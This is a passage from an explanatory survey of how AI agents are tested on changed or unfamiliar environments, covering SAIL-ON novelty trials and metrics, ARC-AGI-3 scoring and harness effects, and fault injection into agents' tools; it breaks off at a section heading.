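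Whether any of these changes is new also depends on the agent. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *NovelGym*, a simulated grid world in which an agent chops down trees, turns the logs into planks and eventually makes a pogo stick. Experimenters can change the layout, objects, recipes, available actions or the cost of each action, and can combine these changes. Goel and colleagues recommend controlling for differences in what agents know and perceive before comparing how well they adapt.

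### One trial from start to finish

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe how a trial works. In a chess version with invented numbers, a program trained on ordinary chess begins the trial with ordinary games, but doesn't know how many there will be. After each game, it reports its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. An estimate above a threshold that the program declares counts as an alarm. Starting with game 31, the evaluators change the rules without announcing it, so that a player who captures a piece also loses one. The new rule stays in force until the trial ends at game 130.

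A second program, the baseline, plays the same sequence. It is a strong player but can't detect or adapt to a change. Both programs start losing at game 31, because exchanges that used to win material no longer do. The baseline keeps losing. The first program reports a change after game 34, learns that captures now carry a penalty, and by game 60 wins nearly as often as it used to. The evaluators then reset the first program so that it can't carry what it has learned into the next trial, and repeat the experiment many times with the change at different points.

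Some robust agents' performance never drops. Holder and colleagues report that this happened when an agent's method didn't depend on what the evaluators had changed.

### Scoring detection

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it. Evaluators report the share of correctly detected trials and the share with a false alarm before the change. They also report the detection delay, which is the number of games or other instances between the change and the alarm. The delay can mislead on its own because it covers only correctly detected trials. For example, an agent that detects only one change in ten still has a perfect delay if it raises those alarms immediately.

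Pinto and colleagues explain why ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program detects changes. Suppose a trial has 10 normal games followed by 100 changed ones. A program that reports a change from the first game onward is right about 100 of the 110 games, or 91%, without having detected anything. In their tests on Angry Birds, one agent scored 93% accuracy on one change even though it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. Another agent, facing a different change, scored only 14%, although it detected that change correctly in 54% of trials with no false alarms. Its score was lower because it was slow to detect the change, needing about 53 game levels on average.

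### Scoring recovery

Two further measures cover how well the agent does its task after the change. Novelty reaction performance compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

NRP = (agent's score after) / (baseline's score before).

Performance task improvement compares the two programs after the change, as the agent's share of their combined scores:

PTI = (agent's score after) / (agent's score after + baseline's score after).

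Suppose the baseline, a program that cannot adapt, wins 0.80 of its games before the change and 0.30 after it, while the agent wins 0.60 after it. The agent's reaction performance is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, meaning it wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. Its task improvement is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the agent won as often as the baseline after the change, and 0.67 means it won twice as often.

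Evaluators also calculate the scores for the first and last tenths of the changed games to see whether the agent improved. If this agent won 0.35 of its games in the first tenth and 0.75 in the last, while the baseline stayed at 0.30, its task improvement would rise from 0.54 to 0.71.

Both measures are needed to see what happened. If the agent won 2% of its games after the change and the baseline won 1%, the task improvement would still be 0.67, although both programs won almost no games. The reaction performance of 0.025 would show this failure. But reaction performance can exceed 1 without any adaptation if the change makes the task easier, which Pinto and colleagues call a "bonus" novelty, or if the agent was stronger than the baseline to begin with.

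Papers also calculate novelty reaction performance in different ways, so comparing their scores can be misleading. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's later score by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier one, which would give the agent in the example 0.43 instead of 0.75. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* uses only the last 100 instances of a test for the agent's score, which leaves out the early losses.

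None of these measures will catch an agent that misses an opportunity unless the baseline or another agent finds it. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides eleven ready-made changes to another simulated grid world and sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the best solution longer, for example when a door needs two keys instead of one. A delta keeps the length the same but requires something different, for example when the blue key opens the door and the yellow one stops working. A shortcut makes the best solution shorter. If the door no longer needs a key, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching one forever. It still reaches its goal every time, so no drop in performance reveals the missed shortcut.

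### Monopoly with altered rules

Monopoly suited the programme because a player has to cope with dice, cards and up to three opponents even before the rules change. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looks only one move ahead. The agent values each position by adding up its property, the rent it expects to collect and pay, and its prospects of completing a colour set. Rents, prices and the odds of each dice roll are adjustable numbers in this sum, so the agent updates them when it observes new values.

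An outside team tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three standard opponents, introducing one change per trial. Four equal players would each win 25% of games. The agent won 76% before any change, and these are its results on the changes that the evaluators rated hard:

| Hard changes to | Correctly detected | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as rents and mortgage rates | 75% | 62% |
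| Classes, such as new types of property or action | 48% | 29% |
| Representation, such as the order of properties on the board | 32% | 82% |

The agent won most often with the kinds of change it detected least. Moving the properties around didn't lower its win rate, whether or not it noticed. New types of property or action lowered its win rate almost to that of a player no better than its opponents. Its rivals in the programme detected at most 24% of those changes, half the agent's rate, yet one of them won 43% of the games. The most likely explanation is that the agent's designers had planned for changes in numbers, so its calculations could include them, but could not include a new type of action.

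Two years later, an overlapping group of researchers presented an agent that could also work out what had changed (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*). The agent predicts the result of each move from its own copy of the rules and compares the prediction with what happens. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is $50 in the agent's copy of the rules. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 left, but the player has $477. It then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 fits, so it updates its rule and plans its next moves with that figure.

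An outside team again ran the evaluation, this time with more than 60 hidden changes to actions, interactions and relations, and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty. In the ninth, hard changes to relations, it detected 80%. It missed some because they only showed up after a rare move. For example, one rule applied only to a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, and in some tournaments the agent never owned them all.

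The agent's reaction performance ranged from 113% to 152% after the changes, compared with 122% to 150% on the same scale before them. Its score fell in five of the nine categories and rose in four. It stayed above 100%, the mark of a complete recovery, mainly because it was a better Monopoly player than the baseline all along. The scores before the changes correspond to win rates from 79% to 98%. The novelties can't explain that spread, since every game was still ordinary Monopoly, and it is wide enough to hide a modest loss or gain.

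Thai and colleagues ran their own test by switching off the part of the agent that handles novelty. After changes to actions, the agent won 83% of games with the novelty handler and 76% without it. The win rates were 82% and 68% after changes to relations, and 90% and 73% after changes to interactions. Although the designers knew the changes this time, the test isolates what the novelty handler contributed.

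### People against programs in Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, often by knocking things onto them. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) combines eight changes to the game, each of a different type, with five physical situations such as rolling, falling and sliding, which gives 40 kinds of test. One change makes gravity point upwards, and another makes round wooden blocks magnetic.

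To avoid changes that make no difference, like the altered gravity in Boult and colleagues' CartPole test, Gamage and colleagues designed every changed level so that a player can't solve it without dealing with the change. They also paired each one with a normal level that has a different solution, so repeating the old shot doesn't work. But this makes the change easy to detect, because a player only has to notice that the usual shot has started to fail.

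Forty-seven volunteers who were not experienced at the game each played ten short trials. Each trial had one to four normal levels and four changed ones. The volunteers detected the change correctly in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first changed level. The best of the programs that had to detect changes for themselves managed about 45%.

The gap in adapting was just as wide for some changes. By the end of their trials, people were passing 92% of levels with inverted gravity. The best of the eleven programs, which fired at random, passed 3%. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, people passed 97% and every program scored zero. Gamage and colleagues attribute the adaptive programs' failure on these two changes to a tool supplied with the game for calculating the bird's path. It assumed the old layout and gravity, and the programs couldn't alter it. So these scores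 show the effect of invalidating a part that a system can't revise, not how well its learning method works on other things.

Where the tool still worked, the best programs did much better. They passed 80% of levels in which an object had a new colour, compared with 95% for people. With magnetic blocks, two learning programs passed 75% and 72%, compared with 69% for people. But the programs had 40 changed levels to learn from while people had four, and after four levels the programs were still behind people. The evaluators had also told all the learning programs when the change arrived and trained them beforehand on normal levels of the same design.

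People sometimes adapted to a change without noticing it. The change they were least likely to report was a slightly stronger updraught, which required only a small correction to their aim. Those who missed it did as well on the changed levels as those who noticed it.

### A home whose resident changes

Other SAIL-ON systems did not control anything. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested OTACON, which uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise what an older person living alone is doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. The data came from four real homes, and a generator produced similar days of data when the experiment needed more.

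OTACON builds a statistical model of normal life in the home and scores each new set of readings by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability of the readings under that model. With natural logarithms, a one-in-ten reading scores 2.3 and a one-in-a-thousand reading scores 6.9. A single high score is weak evidence of a change, since people sometimes do odd things, so OTACON looks for a lasting shift in the scores. When it finds one, it estimates the day the shift began. It discards the older data and retrains on what came afterwards only if its accuracy has dropped.

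Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, with a change between days 30 and 50. The evaluators ran 90 trials for each type of change. In the table, reaction performance is the ratio defined earlier, so 1 means the baseline's accuracy before the change.

| Change | Correctly detected | Average delay in days | Reaction performance, first 20 days | Reaction performance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors come on | 17% | 103 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
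| Resident's routine jumps months ahead | 94% | 14 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Another person's behaviour appears | 90% | 7 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Sensors in one room go dead | 17% | 95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Visitors are present | 91% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 37 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Resident fakes going out for walks | 87% | 19 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Days run at higher speed | 22% | 48 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

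The shifted routine, the other person, the visitors and the faked walks each clearly cut accuracy at first. OTACON detected each of these changes in at least 87% of trials and then regained most or all of the lost accuracy. It rarely detected the extra sensors, the dead sensors or the faster days, but its accuracy held up. Scores above 1 need some caution because some changes added events that were easy to recognise, and OTACON's designers had tuned its classifier more than the baseline's.

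A third system in the study retrained itself after each day, whether or not anything had changed, so it never had to detect anything. It adapted at least as well as OTACON to most of the changes. But it had the advantage of receiving correct answers from the first day, while OTACON received them only after raising the alarm. In a real home, somebody would have to supply those answers, so the main benefit of detection may be knowing when to ask for them.

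Standard statistical alarms did badly in this test. One common method, which tracks rises in a classifier's errors, raised a false alarm in every trial on its usual settings. After tuning, it still raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every type of change, compared with at most 11% for OTACON. Daily life at home is so irregular that a simple alarm can't distinguish a new pattern from an odd day.

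### Half marks for turning back

In tests that use games or sensor readings, the agent has to carry on with its task. Chadwick and colleagues describe a military simulation in which it can also give up. The agent flies a fighter jet on a mission to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The missiles' range stays the same throughout training, and the evaluators then increase it. An agent that doesn't notice the change flies its usual route, loses the jet, and keeps sending more aircraft to be shot down.

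The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target without losses, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. It scores 0.5 if it abandons the mission in time without losses. Chadwick and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the change and understood it well enough to justify turning back.

The scoring also determines how much risk an agent should take. To maximise its score, an agent should continue whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A commander who valued the aircraft much more than the target would want a higher threshold, and could set one by raising the score for an abort. Testers also can't tell from the outcome alone why an agent turned back. An agent that aborted every mission would average 0.5, more than one that succeeded in four missions out of ten and lost a jet in the other six. Testers can identify such an agent by checking the missions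 before the change, which it has no good reason to abort.

### What the programme learned

According to Holder and colleagues' review of the programme, the clearest lesson is that performance after a change doesn't depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Examples include the Monopoly agent that won 82% of its games while missing most of the changes, and the people who corrected their aim without noticing the updraught. Agents also have limited time and computing power, so looking for changes leaves less of both for the task.

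This complicates Kejriwal and colleagues' scale of weak, semi-strong and strong open-world learning, which runs from detection up to adaptation, because a system can adapt to a change without first detecting it. Detection still matters when people need to know that something has changed. A smart home that keeps working when its bedroom sensors fail is robust, but if it doesn't report the failure, people may not know to replace them.

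The agent teams also developed ways to characterise changes, but the review concludes that these didn't significantly help agents adapt. The Monopoly agent, which put the new jail fine straight into its plans, seems to be an exception, possibly because it knew the exact amount, $23. In the final phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to describe changes in a shared language based on the eight types, and knowing that a change is an "interaction" doesn't tell a player what to do. Thai and colleagues switched off detection, characterisation and adaptation together, so their experiment doesn't show how much characterisation contributed.

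Agents that act have an advantage over agents that only watch. A Monopoly player can test a suspicion by making a move and seeing what happens, although the move may cost it money. An image classifier can't learn an unfamiliar animal's name by studying the image longer, so it has to ask someone for a label.

The evaluators sorted their changes into easy, medium and hard, but Holder and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a clear way to measure difficulty in advance, because it depends too much on the agent. When the smart home's resident faked walks, for example, OTACON's accuracy at first fell further with 18 fake walks a day than with six, as the evaluators expected. But it recovered sooner with 18, probably because OTACON had more examples to learn from.

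Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to use random play to predict how hard a change to a game would be for agents to handle. They had 50 agents play Angry Birds levels at random, with and without a change, and collected the successful shots. They rated a change harder if the successful shots after it were fewer or were far from those before it. They rated twelve changes this way and then tested agents designed to handle novelty. These agents passed 39% of levels with changes rated easy, 39% with those rated medium and 22% with those rated hard.

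Nikonova and colleagues regard this as a success on average, with two changes in the wrong class, but the individual results are less encouraging. One of the three hard changes cut the pass rate by 35 percentage points, while the other two cut it by 13 and 10, close to the average of 11 for medium changes. The method identified one very hard change and one that made the game easier, but gave little information about the ten in between. Without a better measure, a report that an agent handles 80% of changes means little unless readers can see what the changes were.

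SAIL-ON's secrecy made that difficult. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the changes and the methods for generating them makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify, though they consider the secrecy essential. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published their results, they could not say what the hard class changes were because the evaluators hadn't told them. The smart-home evaluators found a reasonable compromise by keeping the changes hidden until the tests were over, then publishing them with the software that generates them. Others can now check the work, but a team that wants to surprise a new system has to write new changes.

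### Language-model agents

Most of the SAIL-ON agents predate agents built on large language models. Their designers wrote the rules of Monopoly into them by hand or trained them on a single game. A language model has broad general knowledge and can read a notice that the rules have changed, so the old scores are a poor guide to how agents built on one would do. The experimental design still applies to these newer agents. It includes a normal period, a hidden change, a baseline that cannot adapt, and a record of how performance drops and recovers.

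Gaia2, which researchers at Meta released in September 2025, tests how language-model agents handle changes during a task. An agent runs errands on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Time passes while it works, and new messages can arrive partway through, so its original plan may no longer work. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 42% of the tasks and did badly on those that depended on timing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

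Gaia2 measures whether the agent completes the errand. It doesn't run matched normal errands before each change, so a failure may come from a poor understanding of the task as easily as from trouble adapting. Other tests separate these abilities in different ways. For example, some break an agent's tools, while the game test ARC-AGI-3 makes the agent discover the rules from the start.

Meta also published Gaia2's scenarios, so any laboratory can repeat the test and dispute the marking, which outsiders could not do while SAIL-ON's changes were secret. But developers can also train on the same errands and interruptions, and a model may come to recognise them as a test. A later model's higher score could therefore come from better adaptation or from practice on these scenarios. An evaluator could find out which by testing the model on new, unpublished interruptions of the same kinds and checking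 whether it scores as well.

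## Games whose rules the player must discover

SAIL-ON's evaluators let an agent get used to a world before they changed it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is unfamiliar from the start, and nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, tries to measure with its tests how far AI still falls short of people at learning new things.

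*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours on each turn and picks one of at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player knows which actions are legal but not what they do. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game known only by the code ls20, in which the player carries a symbol around the grid. Some markers rotate or recolour the symbol, and single-use refuelling stations top up the player's energy. A level ends when the player brings a matching symbol to the target. A new player has to work out these rules by moving around.

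The designers kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from the others, so they based a measure of difference, like the D in Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty, on program length. They counted two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions joined together.

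For each game, about ten members of the public made one attempt each at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and this is what it means by calling the games 100% solvable by humans. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

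### Counting actions

An agent's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rules. For each finished level,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the median number among first-time players who finished that level (with an even number of players, the higher of the two middle values). An unfinished level scores zero. The technical report's equation puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, applies the cap afterwards.

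The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level and weight | Actions by people (h) | Actions by agent (a) | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (capped from 1.44) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
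| 6 | 60 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.51 and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 9.51/21, or 45%. If it had finished level 6 at the human pace, it would have scored 74%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which is 15/21 here, so very efficient play early on doesn't make up for getting stuck later. The overall result is the average across games.

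Because of the squaring, a middling score is ambiguous. An agent scores 25% if it finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as people, or if it finishes a quarter of the games in as many actions as people take and completes no levels in the others. Judging whether an agent can cope at all with an unfamiliar world therefore requires the number of levels finished as well as the score.

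The comparison with people is only partly fair. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so 100% means matching a typical successful player. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median after finding that luck could decide the result when an early choice locked players out of the shortest route. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions count toward the score, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves. People had about 20 minutes per game, and ARC Prize paid them $5 for each one they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves.

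### From half a percent to a hundred

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent would score about the same in six-level games if it finished only the easy first level and took three times as many actions as people needed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July.

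Scores had risen sharply by 3 September, when ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a provider adapter. A harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while a provider adapter lets the model use its own company's features for managing a long session. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

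ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, at 100.00%. The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports how some of the newest models did with each harness.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
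| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since the model's standard score is 81.2%. All these scores come from 55 unpublished games, though ARC Prize has to send the games to the companies' servers to test their models. Each score comes from a single run, so a gap of a point or two means little.

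OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% figure. Press reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. The like-for-like comparison is 7.8% against 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in under two months.

### What a model keeps between moves

OpenAI had found the effect in July, when its staff were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to memory. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but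 not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, about forty screens are enough to fill that space.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of a game called cd82, but Sol now finished all six levels. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

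Astra's results show the same effect more strongly. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. With reasoning off, Astra had little private reasoning to retain, so a fuller record of earlier play may account for much of the gain. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

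ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of play. This impressed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who has campaigned for systems that build such symbolic models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

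### Writing the rules down as a program

Schema makes the rule-writing explicit. It is a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program, and it works in a loop:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every move so far through the program and lists each wrong prediction, and the model revises the program.
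3. The harness searches for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, which uses up no actions in the real game.
4. It plays the sequence one move at a time, and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

In ls20, for example, the program predicts that the symbol will stay orange after the next move, but it turns blue. The harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model adds a rule about markers that change colour. Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent could only adjust rules that its designers had written, but this model can add a kind of rule that nobody gave it. Eisenberg and colleagues thought only a model's human builder could do that.

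Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary programming harness that already let it keep notes and run code, and 99.2% in Schema. In Schema, it finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

They then removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. These tests used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

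| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for a plan | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the part that reacts to surprise caused the biggest loss. Without it, the agent assumed in one level of ls20 that it could reuse the refuelling stations. Events in the game contradicted this, but the agent continued with its plan for another 42 actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. Replaying old moves prevented a different mistake. In another game, a version without the replay step revised its program to fit the current level better, but the revised program could explain only 65.2% of the agent's whole history,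 down from 97.7%.

All of these scores come from public games, and the foundation keeps such scores off its official leaderboard because designers can tune a system to games they can see. It's also unclear whether the choice of games raised or lowered the scores, since the public games are easier than the hidden ones according to the technical report but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. Comparisons within the experiment are more reliable because every version played the same games.

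### The model or the engineering around it

ARC Prize used a bare harness because it wants to measure general intelligence, and it argues that a generally intelligent system won't need people to prepare it for each new task. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With Claude Opus 4.6, a harness from Duke University raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. A high score with such a harness partly reflects the skill of the people who built it, and that skill doesn't necessarily carry over to the next game.

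According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model on its own, because a model is always tested with some technical set-up around it. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It has since started publishing scores from both kinds of set-up, labelled separately, because it says they measure different things.

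That seems right, because the models rank differently on the two harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and about two points behind it with the adapters. A harness that discards private reasoning favours models that write good notes, so it is no more neutral than one that keeps the reasoning. In the terms used for the warehouse, the adapter score is closer to measuring capability, while the standard score measures performance under a handicap.

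Harnesses also differ in how much of the answer they contain. The foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, while a provider adapter contains nothing about games. Schema is in between, because it contains no rules for any particular game but imposes a method that suits worlds with fixed, discoverable rules. Some evidence suggests that the method is general. On DiG-bench, a separate set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it, both at medium reasoning effort.

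Engineering can also help agents play games that their designers have never seen. The foundation's 2026 competition required systems to run offline and scored them on hidden games. The winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than any single component. For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the practical course is to test the model in the harness it will run in, and to test it again when either changes.

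### New worlds and changed ones

ARC-AGI-3 gives good evidence that the best agents can now learn a small, unfamiliar world in fewer moves than most people who succeed at it, whereas in March they could hardly learn one at all.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment, but not whether it can adapt when a familiar one changes. In the altered environment, the agent must stop trusting rules that have worked before it can learn the new ones. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can tell from the start that the game is new, so it has reason to explore and no established rules to mislead it. Later levels add new elements but don't contradict what the agent learned in earlier ones. The refuelling stations in ls20 come closest to testing adaptation to change, but there the agent had guessed wrong rather than learned a rule that later changed. An evaluator could test this adaptation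 by borrowing SAIL-ON's design. The evaluator would let an agent finish four levels, silently reverse one of the rules it has confirmed, and compare its performance on the next level with that of an agent whose rules stayed the same.

Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A player can undo a move or restart a level, and a failed experiment wastes only a few actions, so it makes sense to try things just to see what happens. A warehouse robot, by contrast, can't safely drive into a shelf to find out whether it is solid. Nothing in the games changes until the player moves, so an agent can also think for as long as it needs.

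The test also doesn't reward an agent for recognising that it should stop. The agent has nobody to ask, and if it gives up, it scores zero for every level it leaves unfinished. Chadwick and colleagues' fighter pilot, by contrast, could earn half marks by turning back. Two agents with perfect scores could therefore behave very differently where continuing was dangerous. The foundation plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, but according to Faisal it will focus on inventing new ideas, so it probably won't measure that difference either.

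## Experiments that break an agent's tools

Agents at work learn about the world through tools such as file readers, databases and web services. Unlike the screen in ARC-AGI-3, which always shows the true state of the game, these tools can time out, deny access or return only part of the data. To study how agents cope, evaluators make a tool fail on purpose, which engineers call fault injection.

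Engineers used this method long before language models existed, putting faults into hardware, operating systems and the connections between programs to check whether the rest of a system kept working. Netflix went further and caused failures in services its customers were using, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army, a collection of programs that caused such failures automatically, and applies the same approach to agents.

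Ordinary software handles an error the way its programmer specified. A language model interprets the tool's reply, so the content of a faulty reply can matter as much as the failure itself. Fault injectors for agents therefore sit between the agent and its tools and tamper with some of the replies. They delay a reply, replace it with an error message or alter its data. Evaluators also run the same tasks without faults for comparison.

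### Kinds of fault

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) separates content faults, where a reply arrives but is wrong or unusable, from timing faults, where the reply arrives late or not at all.

| Fault | Class | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Content, loud | "Access denied" |
| Unusable reply | Content, usually loud | A line of text where the figures should be |
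| Wrong data | Content, silent | October's sales under November's heading |
| Partial data | Content, silent | The first 500 of 1,000 sales |
| Delay | Timing | The right figures, half a minute late |
| Hang | Timing | Nothing, however long it waits |

A loud fault shows the agent that something has failed. In a silent fault, the tool returns plausible but wrong or incomplete data and no error message. Whether a fault is silent depends partly on what else the reply contains. If a sales file arrives with 500 rows but its header gives the total as 1,000, an attentive agent can tell that half are missing.

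Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs it, a transient one clears up by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes. The agent has to work out which kind it faces, because retrying makes sense after a brief network failure but is useless if someone has deleted the file. In that case, the agent should find another source or report that the figures are unavailable. If the fault is silent, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

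### Fifteen models near the ceiling

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from two existing tests to evaluate 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA, the predecessor of Gaia2, provided 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles requests such as changing a booking. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

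The injector interfered with each tool call with a probability of 20%. To separate fault tolerance from general skill, Rabanser and colleagues divided each model's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and capped the result at 1:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 57% with faults scores 0.95, as does one that drops from 20% to 19%. The ratio covers both robustness and resilience, as those terms were used for the warehouse robots, because an agent that falters but recovers in time scores the same as one that never falters.

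Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA. Rewording the instructions produced much larger differences between models than breaking their tools did, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive.

A 20% fault rate sounds harsh, but the faults were mild. Ninety percent of them were timeouts, server errors, refusals for sending too many requests, or network failures, all of which are loud. Many may also have disappeared before the agent saw them. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself retries a faulted call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail with probability

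0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105,

so a fault would reach the agent on 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have an 81% chance of meeting no fault at all. Partial data, which made up 5% of the faults, would appear about once in a thousand calls. The accompanying description has the agent doing the retrying, so the experiment may have been harder than the pseudocode implies. Either way, a new call had a good chance of working, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disruptions cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

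### Faults taken from bug reports

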